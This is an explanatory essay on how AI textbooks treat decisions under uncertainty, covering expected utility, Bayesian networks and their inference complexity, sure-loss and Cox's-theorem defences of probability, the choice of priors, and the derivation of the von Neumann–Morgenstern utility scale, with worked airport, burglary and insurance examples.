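# Probability and utility in AI agents: the standard Bayesian framework and its imprecise and bounded alternatives

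## How AI textbooks frame action under uncertainty

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts on observations of its surroundings, such as a robot or a program. Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will bring about. In *Algorithms for Decision Making*, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022) describe a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. The radar can miss a plane, and nobody can predict exactly how quickly a pilot will react to the alarm. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose under such uncertainty.

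AI took its standard account of how to act under uncertainty from statistics and economics. Under the standard account, a rational agent holds one probability distribution over everything it is unsure of and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The agent assigns each possible result a number for how much it values that result, then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average, called expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli introduced expected utility in 1738, Thomas Bayes's work on inference appeared posthumously in 1763, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximizing expected utility from axioms about preference in 1944. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since challenged almost every part of this account, and some have built theories that omit one or more parts.

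### The airport problem

Russell and Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence*, open their part on uncertainty with a section on acting. Lecturers take from the book the example of a traveller who must decide how long before a flight to leave home for the airport. A90 is the plan of leaving 90 minutes ahead, A120 the plan of leaving two hours ahead, and so on. *Rational decisions*, a lecture adapted from Russell's slides, lists four obstacles to knowing whether A90 will work. The traveller cannot see the state of the roads or know what other drivers intend; traffic reports contain errors; a tyre may go flat; and traffic is too complex to model in full.

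An agent that reasons in logic alone can hold a statement to be true, false or unknown. According to *Uncertainty* (2004), a National University of Singapore lecture, such an agent can assert that leaving 25 minutes ahead (A25) is enough, and probably be wrong, or it can say that A25 works if there is no accident on the bridge, it does not rain and the tyres hold. In *Uncertainty, Rationality, Probability*, the Edinburgh lecturer Innes adds closed roads and meteorites to the list, and attaches the same list to A90 and A180. Since these two plans carry the same conditions, the traveller has no logical reason to prefer one to the other, or to act on either, because nobody can check all the conditions before setting out.

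Planning methods that don't use probabilities run into the same difficulty. A conformant plan succeeds whatever the state of the world, without the agent having to observe anything. A contingency plan branches depending on what the agent observes. No departure time gives a conformant plan. Even A1440, which means leaving a full day ahead, could fail, and it would also require the traveller to spend a night in the terminal.

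Medical diagnosis has a similar structure. The rule "toothache implies cavity" is false because gum disease and abscesses also cause toothache, and the reverse rule is false because some cavities do not hurt. Innes gives three reasons why nobody can repair such rules by adding exceptions: laziness, because the complete list would take too much work; theoretical ignorance, because medicine has no complete theory of the subject; and practical ignorance, because the dentist has not run every test on this patient. Probability summarizes all the exceptions in a number. In Innes's example, a patient with a toothache has an 80% chance of a cavity. The chance is 40% if the patient also has a history of gum disease, and a thorough inspection of the mouth can bring it almost to zero. These figures are consistent because each is relative to different evidence.

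To decide when to leave, the agent needs both probabilities and a measure of how good or bad each result would be. An agent that cared only about its chance of catching the plane would leave a day or even a week early. Poole and Mackworth (2023) give an extreme example in the chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* of *Artificial Intelligence*, a second textbook of that name. An agent that cared only about minimising its chance of injury in a car accident, they write, would never get into a car, walk down a pavement or even go to the ground floor of a building.

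### Actions as gambles

Some vocabulary makes this exact. A state is one complete way the world might be, as far as it matters to the decision; AI textbooks also use the terms "possible world" and "atomic event". An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the drive takes more than two hours. An outcome is what the agent ends up with when it takes a particular action in a particular state. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number measuring how much the agent values an outcome. An action then amounts to a gamble: a list of payoffs, one for each state. Its expected utility is the sum of those payoffs, each multiplied by the agent's credence in the state:

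$$E[U(a)] = \sum_{s} p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here p(s) is the agent's credence in state s, and U(a,s) is the utility of the outcome of taking action a in that state. On the standard account, a rational agent takes an action that maximizes this sum.

In the airport example, the lecture *Uncertainty* gives credences in arriving on time of 0.70 for A90, 0.95 for A120 and 0.9999 for A1440. If an early start succeeds whenever a later one would have, these figures determine the probabilities of four states, which differ in how much time the journey needs. The traveller has to supply the utilities. Suppose that catching the flight is worth 100 points and missing it 0, and that each half hour between leaving home and the scheduled departure subtracts one point. A90 then loses 3 points, A120 loses 4 and A1440 loses 48.

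| Time the journey needs | Credence | A90 | A120 | A1440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes or less | 0.70 | 97 | 96 | 52 |
| 90 to 120 minutes | 0.25 | −3 | 96 | 52 |
| 2 to 24 hours | 0.0499 | −3 | −4 | 52 |
| More than 24 hours | 0.0001 | −3 | −4 | −48 |
| Expected utility | | 67 | 91 | 51.99 |

Each column is a gamble. The expected utility of A90 is 0.70 × 97 + 0.30 × (−3) = 67, and the other two are calculated the same way. By this measure, the traveller should leave two hours ahead, even though A1440 is the plan most likely to succeed.

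The best plan depends on both the probabilities and the utilities. A1440 would overtake A120 if the utility of missing the flight fell below about −782, on the scale where catching it is worth 100. Innes gives A90 a 95% chance and A180 a 99% chance. With the utilities above, A180 has the higher expected utility, 93 to 92, but if the penalty for time were doubled, A90 would win by 89 to 87. The figures in both lectures represent an agent's beliefs rather than traffic survey data, and two rational agents with different beliefs may leave at different times.

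An agent that chooses by average utility needs utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. Russell and Song show this in *Rational Decisions* with two options, one leading to a utility of 0 or 40 and the other to 20 or 30. At even odds the averages are 20 and 25, so the second option is better. Squaring every utility keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the first option becomes better. An agent that compared only the worst outcome of each option would choose the second in both cases, so it needs only the ranking. The standard theory derives a scale with meaningful distances from axioms about preference.

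In the airport table, the action does not affect the probabilities of the states, because the traveller's departure does not cause or clear a traffic jam. Actions often do affect these probabilities, as in Poole and Mackworth's example of a delivery robot. The robot chooses between a short route past a staircase and a long route with less chance of a fall. It also chooses whether to wear heavy protective pads, which soften an accident without preventing one. The four combinations of choices, each with or without an accident, give eight outcomes. Because the route changes the chance of an accident, the calculation has to use the probability of an accident given the action.

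Kochenderfer and colleagues include this in their general formula, along with what the agent has just observed. In *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of their book, a holidaymaker hears a forecast of rain that is right 90% of the time. Rain has utility −1 without an umbrella and −0.1 with one; sun has utility 1 without an umbrella and 0.9 with one. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and leaving it behind has expected utility 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

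Expected utility sets a standard for an agent's choices but doesn't specify how the agent must make them. Russell and Song point out that a lookup table can play perfect noughts and crosses without storing any probabilities or utilities.

Disputes about this standard draw on a distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the agent knows the probabilities, as when it bets on drawing a red ball from an urn in which exactly a third of the balls are red. Under ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, the agent knows the probabilities only in part or not at all, as when it bets on black and the remaining balls are black and yellow in an unknown mixture.

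### What the textbooks cover

The main textbooks follow much the same order, teaching probability first, then utility, then decisions over many steps. Pearson still offered the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. The book covers search, games and logic before uncertainty, which fills seven chapters and about 265 pages. Three of these chapters cover probabilistic reasoning, three cover single decisions, sequences of decisions and decisions among several agents, and one covers programs that express probability models. Worst-case reasoning appears much earlier, in the chapter on games against an opponent. The third edition had a section of about five pages called "Other Approaches to Uncertain Reasoning", but the fourth edition's table of contents lists no such section.

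Poole and Mackworth order their textbook, now in its third edition (2023), by what the agent knows for certain. At first the agent knows both what is true in the world and what its actions will do. The next part removes certainty about the world, and the part after that removes certainty about the effects of actions and introduces utility. They also give some space to limits on computation. *Agent Design Space*, from their second edition, contrasts perfect rationality, in which the agent reasons about the best action without regard to its limited computing resources, with bounded rationality, in which it chooses the best action it can find with the resources it has.

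Kochenderfer and colleagues sort problems by the source of the uncertainty: the effects of actions, the model of the problem, the current state of the world, and the behaviour of other agents. They introduce the expected-utility principle in chapter 6 and rely on it in the rest of the book. One footnote cites Fabio Cuzzolin's *The Geometry of Uncertainty* for other ways to represent uncertainty, and another cites a critique of the preference axioms.

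Both books discuss choices that break the expected-utility rule, mostly as facts about people. Kochenderfer and colleagues cover them in a three-page section titled "Irrationality" and call the study of human decisions a secondary interest, since their aim is to build useful systems. Poole and Mackworth present prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point. In *Prospect Theory*, they class it as a description of human behaviour, in contrast to utility theory, which is a standard for rational agents. This treatment largely overlooks the possibility that a well-designed machine might have good reason to follow another rule. Poole and Mackworth do allow for it in *Preferences and Utility*, where they tell readers who dislike the consequences of the axioms to ask which axiom they would give up.

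### The assumptions behind the calculation

*One-Off Decisions*, from the first edition of Poole and Mackworth, states that, in basic decision theory, the agent knows which actions it can carry out, a probability distribution describes the effects of each action, and utilities express the agent's preferences. Rival theories drop several assumptions made here and in the usual accounts of how agents learn and compute.

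- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives mixing both with the same third lottery. If the traveller prefers A120 to A1440, the preference must hold even when there is an even chance that a strike will keep the traveller at home under either plan.
- Complete and continuous preferences: of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and no outcome is so important that no probability can offset it. There must be some chance of missing the flight, however small, that the traveller would accept for an extra hour in bed.
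- One probability distribution: the agent has a single credence for each event, under ambiguity as much as under risk. In an unfamiliar city the traveller might be able to say only that A120 has between a 50% and a 95% chance of working. Its expected utility then lies anywhere from 46 to 91, while A1440 stands at 51.99, and the formula gives no verdict.
- A true model among the hypotheses: the possibilities the agent considers include the way the world really is. Bayes' rule moves belief around among those possibilities and cannot add a new one. A traveller who has never considered that the flight might leave from a different airport will not discover it by updating on traffic reports.
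- Free computation: working out the best action costs no time or memory. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that solving even a single decision is in general NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Russell and Subramanian argue that perfect rationality "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements" on real machines, and they propose to judge an agent by whether it runs the best program its hardware allows.

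## Holding and revising beliefs with a single probability distribution

The formula for expected utility needs a credence for every state. On the standard account, these credences come from a single function p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives two conditions that p must satisfy:

- The impossible event has probability 0, the event that contains every state has probability 1, and every other event has a probability from 0 to 1.
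- If X and Y cannot both happen, p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y).

Other familiar rules follow. For instance, exactly one of X and not-X must happen, so p(not X) = 1 − p(X).

The conditional probability of X given E is the share of E's probability that lies in states where X is also true, p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E), as long as p(E) is above zero. Multiplying out gives p(X and E) = p(X | E) p(E). Since "X and E" is the same event as "E and X", its probability also equals p(E | X) p(X). Setting the two products equal and dividing by p(E) gives Bayes' rule:

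$$p(X \mid E) = \frac{p(E \mid X)\,p(X)}{p(E)}$$

Bayes' rule is useful because an agent often knows how likely a cause is to produce some evidence, but wants to know how likely the cause is given that evidence. For example, a dentist may know how often cavities cause toothache and want to know how likely a patient with a toothache is to have a cavity.

This derivation does not prove that there is only one consistent way to update on evidence, although *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) presents it as such a proof. The algebra only relates credences that an agent holds at the same moment. Conditioning is an additional rule about how credences change over time. It requires an agent who learns E and nothing else to replace p(X) with p(X | E). An agent could accept Bayes' rule as an equation and still adopt a different credence in X after learning E.

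### Bayesian networks

A distribution over 30 true-or-false variables has more than a billion entries. A Bayesian network can store it in far less space if each variable depends directly on only a few others. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter from an older edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, defines such a network as a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a parent to a variable it directly influences. Each node also has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

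Any joint distribution breaks up into a product in which each variable is conditional on all the variables before it in some order. The network keeps only the parents, because, given their values, the other earlier variables make no difference:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i))$$

With 30 variables and five parents each, the tables hold 960 numbers.

The chapter's main example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A homeowner has a burglar alarm that minor earthquakes sometimes set off. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone the homeowner at work if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes a ringing telephone for the alarm, and Mary sometimes misses it because she plays loud music.

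| Variable | Parents | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.95 with both, 0.94 with a burglary only, 0.29 with an earthquake only, 0.001 with neither |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 if it rings, 0.05 if not |
| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 if it rings, 0.01 if not |

These ten numbers determine all 32 entries of the joint distribution. Keeping the count this low depends on adding causes before their effects. A designer who started with the two calls, then added the earthquake, the burglary and finally the alarm, would need 31 numbers, as many as the full joint distribution requires.

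An algorithm called variable elimination finds the probability of a burglary, given that both neighbours call, by removing the other variables one at a time.

1. If the alarm is ringing, both neighbours call with probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it is silent, they do so with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
2. To remove the alarm, average these two figures by the chance that it rings. With a burglary and no earthquake, the result is 0.94 × 0.63 + 0.06 × 0.0005 = 0.59223. It is 0.59853 with both, 0.18306 with an earthquake alone and 0.00113 with neither.
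3. To remove the earthquake, average again with weights 0.002 and 0.998. Both neighbours call with probability 0.59224 if there is a burglary and 0.00149 if there is not.
4. Multiply by the priors, 0.001 and 0.999, to get 0.000592 and 0.001492.
5. Divide the burglary figure by the total: 0.000592 / 0.002084 ≈ 0.284.

The two calls raise the credence in a burglary from 0.1% to about 28%. The remaining probability consists of a 30% chance that the alarm went off for no listed reason, a 24% chance that it never went off and an 18% chance that an earthquake set it off.

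Plain enumeration gets the same answer by multiplying entries from all five tables for every combination of the unobserved variables. It recalculates the products in step 1 many times, and its running time roughly doubles with each extra variable. Variable elimination stores each partial result, so the time and memory it needs depend on the size of the largest intermediate table. It can also skip variables that don't affect the answer, such as Mary's call when the homeowner only wants to know whether John will call after a burglary.

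### Sampling

An agent can also estimate the answer by simulation. In rejection sampling, a program draws a value for each variable, causes first, and discards every run that contradicts the evidence. The chapter illustrates this with a lawn that either rain or a sprinkler can wet. Out of 100 runs, 27 had the sprinkler on, and it rained in 8 of those. The estimated chance of rain, given that the sprinkler is on, was 0.296, and the true value is 0.3. In the burglary network, however, both neighbours call in only about two runs in a thousand, so a program given that evidence would discard nearly every run. The share of usable runs falls exponentially as the number of observed variables grows.

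Likelihood weighting fixes the observed variables at their known values, simulates the others and weights each run by the probability of the evidence given the simulated values. It discards no runs, but 999 in every 1,000 would still contain no burglary. Most runs would have a weight of only 0.0005, so a few with much larger weights would dominate the estimate.

Markov chain Monte Carlo begins with any complete assignment of values that fits the evidence. It then redraws one unobserved variable at a time, given the current values of all the others. As the run gets longer, the fraction of time it spends in each state approaches that state's probability given the evidence, but the proof of this does not establish how long a run is needed for a good approximation.

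### When inference is hard

No known method is fast on every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that networks can encode satisfiability problems, which ask whether a formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. One way is to set each variable by a fair coin toss and add a node that is true exactly when the formula is. That node has a probability above zero only if the formula has a solution. With n variables, multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions, so exact inference is at least as hard as counting them. Complexity theorists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding a single one.

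Approximation does not help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within a fixed factor, or to within a fixed margin smaller than one half, is NP-hard. An estimate within a fixed factor is zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so it would settle whether the formula has a solution. An estimate within such a margin would also be enough, because a solver could condition on the formula being true, use the estimate to find a possible value for the first variable, fix that value and go on to the next. Randomized algorithms do no better under standard assumptions.

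These results concern the worst case, and many real networks are easier because of their shape. If at most one path connects any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, as in the burglary network, exact inference takes time proportional to the total size of the tables. More generally, the amount of computation depends on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Finding the treewidth involves connecting all parents that share a child, ignoring the arrows' directions, and grouping the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the grouping that keeps that cluster as small as possible. For the burglary network, it is 2.

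In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note that the standard algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. Engineers therefore try to limit the number of parents of each variable. Kwisthout and colleagues also prove that, under a common conjecture about satisfiability, no algorithm can be fast on arbitrary networks of large treewidth. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends checking the treewidth, not the number of variables, before giving up on an exact answer.

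Inference in a network can also be tractable because of the probabilities in its tables. In 1997 Dagum and Luby published a fast randomized approximation for networks in which no variable comes close to being determined by its parents. For each value of a variable, the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability across all the parents' values must not grow too quickly with the size of the network. The coin-toss encoding breaks this condition because its last node is certain to be true in some cases and certain to be false in others. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) points out that the method's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the running time.

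Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that the difficulty affects choices as well as beliefs. In Liu's model, an agent knows the process that generates a signal but has no table showing how likely each signal is in each state, like an investor who knows how a firm prepares its accounts. Under a standard complexity assumption, no fast algorithm picks the best action after every signal, even when only two signals are possible, unless one action is best in every state. But sampling works if the agent needs only a nearly optimal payoff on average and the number of possible signals is limited. Some theorists respond to such results by making the amount of computation part of the design problem.

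### The sure-loss argument

The best-known defence of the axioms uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey in "Truth and Probability". The argument needs a link between belief and behaviour. *Probabilism* sets out the betting interpretation, on which an agent's credence in a proposition is the most the agent would pay, in pounds, for a ticket worth £1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise.

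Suppose an agent prices a ticket on a at 0.4, a ticket on b at 0.3 and a ticket on "a or b" at 0.8. A bookmaker sells it the ticket on "a or b" and buys the other two from the agent. The agent's gains and losses are as follows.

| | Only a true | Only b true | Both true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "a or b" at 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sells a at 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
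| Sells b at 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The agent loses at least 10p whatever happens, because it values the ticket on "a or b" at 80p and the separate tickets on a and b at only 70p together, even though the pair always pays at least as much. Any price from 40p to 70p for "a or b" would have been consistent with the other two.

The general theorem is that any set of prices that breaks the probability axioms exposes the agent to a sure loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* adds the converse, that prices from a probability function never expose the agent to a sure loss. At such prices, every ticket and every collection of tickets has an expected gain of zero, so no collection can lose in every state.

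The argument assumes that the agent has one price at which it will buy or sell each ticket. Hájek starts from this assumption and later relaxes it. An agent whose buying price is below its selling price can avoid a sure loss without having a single probability for each event. The argument also assumes that the price of several bets together is the sum of their separate prices, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle. This is reasonable for small stakes, but not for someone who badly needs one pound and has little use for a second.

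Conditioning needs a separate argument. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that an agent can abandon conditioning and still be safe from this kind of betting, as long as its new credences are also probabilities. Later writers therefore devised bets spread over time. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), the prices correspond to an agent with credence 0.2 in E and 0.5 in S given E, which will nevertheless move to 0.6 in S if it learns E. The bookmaker sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true. The bookmaker also buys from it, for 50 cents, a $1 ticket on S that is void if E is false. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on S for 60 cents. The agent then gains 8 cents on E and loses 10 on the two S tickets, a net loss of 2 cents. If E is false, it loses the 2 cents it paid for the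 first ticket. The bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will respond to E, so the argument counts against a plan to depart from conditioning but has less force against an unplanned departure.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability from common sense, with no mention of bets. He started with a function Bel that assigns a real number to the agent's belief in V given U. The informal version of the theorem has two premises:

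- The agent's belief in not-V given U depends only on its belief in V given U, through some function S.
- The agent's belief in "V and W" given U depends only on its belief in V given U and its belief in W given both V and U, through some function F.

For probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. The conclusion is that Bel must be a probability function up to a change of scale.

The two premises alone do not establish this result. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern lists the extra premises in Jeff Paris's rigorous proof. Beliefs range from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain, S is decreasing, and F is continuous and strictly increasing above zero. These are fairly mild, but Paris also needs a density premise: for any three numbers between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, there must be four events, each contained in the one before, such that the degrees of belief in the second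 given the first, the third given the second, and the fourth given the third match those numbers within that margin. A finite domain cannot satisfy this premise because it yields only finitely many degrees of belief.

The premise fills a gap in the proof. With four nested events, there are two ways to combine the three beliefs that link each event to the next. Both ways must give the same result, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The proof requires this equation for all values of x, y and z, but the argument establishes it only for values that occur together in some nested chain.

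In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Halpern exploits the gap with a domain of twelve states in four groups of three. Within the groups, the states have weights in the ratios 3:2:6, 5:6:8, 3:8:8 and 3:2:14. Halpern starts with the ordinary probabilities that these weights give. He changes them only when the evidence leaves all three states of the last group open, by moving a tiny amount δ from the first of those states to the second.

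The first group now requires F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and the second requires F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19. If the equation held for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, then F(3/5, 5/19) would equal F(3/11, 11/19). But the last group requires F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 and the third requires F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, so the equation fails. Halpern shows that these beliefs still satisfy both of Cox's premises, with a smooth, decreasing S and a smooth, increasing F, although no change of scale turns them into probabilities.

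In the follow-up, Halpern acknowledges that Cox had explicitly assumed the equation for all values, and describes several repairs. One adds an endless supply of irrelevant coin tosses to the domain. Another requires the same S and F to apply across many finite domains, which together provide the missing values. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), Terenin and Draper find a related error in the version by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who insisted on finite sets. They also prove a variant that covers finite domains.

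The repair across many domains seems to add only a modest requirement for an agent meant to reason in the same way about any problem. Halpern's non-probabilistic beliefs are also very close to probabilities, and Halpern does not suggest giving up probability. The premise that every belief is a real number is more demanding, because it requires any two events to be comparable in likelihood.

### The accuracy argument

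The philosopher James Joyce proposed another defence in 1998, building on a result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It treats credences as estimates of truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and penalizes each by the square of its error. Take the earlier credences of 0.4 in a, 0.3 in b and 0.8 in "a or b". Raising the first two by a thirtieth and lowering the third by a thirtieth makes them consistent with the axioms. The total penalty then falls from 0.490 to 0.487 if only a is true, from 0.690 to 0.687 if only b is, from 0.890 to 0.887 if neither is, and from 0.890 to 0.820 if both are. Every set of credences that violates the axioms has a rival that is more accurate whichever propositions are true, and no set that satisfies the axioms has such a rival.

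The result depends on how one measures inaccuracy. If the penalty uses the plain distance instead of its square, the penalties for "both" and "neither" in this example always add up to 3, so any rival that lowers one raises the other. Defenders reply that the plain distance is a bad measure because an agent with credence 0.6 in rain would expect a lower penalty from moving to certainty, with no new evidence.

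### Choosing a prior

An agent can meet the requirements of all these arguments and still start from almost any credences. In the burglary example, two calls are about 397 times as likely with a burglary as without one, so a prior of 0.001 leads to a credence of 28% in a burglary, while a prior of 0.01 leads to 80%.

Crime statistics could settle that prior, but many questions have no such record. The oldest rule for these cases is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the agent has no reason to tell apart. It works well for a die, but for continuous quantities it can give contradictory answers. Suppose the traveller knows only that the 60-kilometre drive to the airport takes between one and two hours. Indifference over the time gives a credence of 1/2 that 90 minutes is enough. But the same information means that the average speed is between 30 and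 60 kilometres an hour. Arriving within 90 minutes requires an average of at least 40, so indifference over the speed gives a credence of 2/3. Speed is inversely proportional to time, so equal intervals of time do not correspond to equal intervals of speed, and the agent cannot be indifferent over both.

The principle of maximum entropy generalizes the principle of indifference to agents that have some information about the possibilities. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the agent picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows. In an example by Jaynes, an agent knows only that a die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The rule gives probabilities that rise steadily from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six. If the agent knows only a finite list of possibilities, it assigns them equal probabilities.

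*From Hume to Jaynes* classes maximum entropy, like Bayes' rule, as a logical constraint on rational inference. But for continuous quantities it has the same problem as the principle of indifference, because the most even distribution over times is not the most even distribution over speeds. Treating equal ratios as equally likely gives the same answer for the drive, about 0.585, whether the traveller thinks in times or speeds. However, the traveller needs a reason to use ratios, which ignorance alone does not provide.

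Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti accept that rational agents may start from different priors, and rely on evidence to bring their credences closer together. A second piece of evidence as strong as the two calls, and independent of them given whether there was a burglary, would raise the credences of 28% and 80% to 99.4% and 99.9%. But an agent whose prior for burglary was exactly zero would stay at zero.

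## From preferences to a utility function

The airport example used invented utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* explains that they took the probabilities as given by nature. Their agent therefore chooses among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities.

Write L ≿ M if the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M if it is indifferent. The mixture αL + (1 − α)N gives lottery L with probability α and lottery N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

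- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N.
- Independence: for any N and any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≿ αM + (1 − α)N.

If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, some function u assigns a number to each outcome x so that

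$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)$$

Here L(x) is the probability that L yields x. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* also proves that, conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

The continuity axiom above assumes strict preference on both sides of M, which avoids a problem in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025). That paper proves the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but it states continuity for L ≿ M ≿ N, with strict preference only between L and N. When M is L itself, this version requires some mixture of L with the worse lottery N to be better than L, which independence rules out. Li's axioms therefore allow no strict preferences, and the checked proof covers only agents that are indifferent among all lotteries.

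### Building the scale

Dean, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, proves the theorem by constructing the utility function.

1. If L ≻ M, the agent prefers mixtures with more of L in them. By independence, any mixture of the two is better than M alone, and diluting that mixture with more M makes it worse.
2. Take the best and the worst outcome, and any outcome x that lies strictly between them. By continuity, some gambles between best and worst are better than x and some are worse. By step 1, the better gambles all have a higher chance of the best outcome than the worse ones, so there is a boundary between them. The gamble on the boundary cannot be better than x, because continuity would then supply a gamble just below the boundary that was still better. For the same reason it cannot be worse. By completeness, the agent is indifferent between that gamble and x.
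3. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
4. Now take any lottery, such as a 25% chance of x and a 75% chance of y. By independence, the agent does not mind if someone replaces x and y with their equivalent gambles. The result contains only the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best is 0.25u(x) + 0.75u(y), which is the expected utility of the original lottery. By step 1, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher figure.

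An interviewer can measure utilities in the same way. In the airport table, the best outcome is catching the flight after leaving 90 minutes ahead, and the worst is missing it after leaving a full day ahead. To place the outcome of catching it after leaving a day ahead, the interviewer offers the traveller either that outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose the traveller takes the gamble when the chance of the best outcome is 90%, refuses it at 50%, takes it at 75%, refuses it at 65% and is indifferent at 69%. The utility is then 0.69. Similar questions about the other outcomes might give these results:

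| Outcome | Elicited utility | Points in the airport table |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves 90 minutes ahead, catches flight | 1 | 97 |
| Leaves two hours ahead, catches flight | 0.993 | 96 |
| Leaves a day ahead, catches flight | 0.690 | 52 |
| Leaves 90 minutes ahead, misses flight | 0.310 | −3 |
| Leaves two hours ahead, misses flight | 0.303 | −4 |
| Leaves a day ahead, misses flight | 0 | −48 |

With the credences used earlier, the expected utilities are 0.793 for A90, 0.959 for A120 and 0.690 for A1440. The plans rank in the same order as before because the points equal the elicited utilities multiplied by 145, minus 48.

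### What the numbers mean

Any other scale v that fits the same preferences must have the form v(x) = a·u(x) + c, with a above zero. The agent is indifferent between x and its equivalent gamble, so v has to give them equal value:

$$v(x) = u(x)\,v(\text{best}) + (1-u(x))\,v(\text{worst})$$

Once someone has chosen values for the best and worst outcomes, this equation determines the rest. *Simple Decisions* compares utilities to temperatures, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Li gives an example in which a holiday in Paris has utility 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0, and lists 5, 3.5 and 1 as an equivalent scale. The 3.5 should be 3.8, because the new scale multiplies each utility by 4 and adds 1. An agent with Rome at 3.5 would give it up for a 65% chance of Paris and a 35% chance of the village, but the original agent would not.

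Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, it is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another. For the same reason, two people's utilities cannot be compared on their own. If one traveller's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, the second traveller does not necessarily care more about the flight. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption about how to match the scales, which cannot be derived from their choices among lotteries.

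A utility of 0.69 for a day in the terminal describes which gambles the traveller would accept in its place, not how much the traveller would enjoy the day. Another traveller who enjoyed the day just as much but was warier of gambling would give it a higher utility.

### Risk aversion

*Simple Decisions* illustrates attitudes to risk with a choice between $50 and a 50% chance of $100. An agent whose utility rises in a straight line with money is indifferent. If the utility curve is concave, so that it flattens as the amount grows, the agent prefers the sure $50 and is risk-averse. If utility is the square root of money, $50 has utility 7.07 and the gamble has expected utility 0.5 × √100 = 5. A sure $25 also has utility 5, so this agent would swap the gamble for any sure sum above $25.

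Concave utility explains why people buy insurance even though it costs them money on average. Suppose a household owns £100,000 and has a 1% chance of losing £90,000 of it. The average loss is £900. If the household's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it will pay up to about £2,280 for full cover. If its utility is instead minus one divided by its wealth, which is a more sharply curved function, it will pay up to about £8,260.

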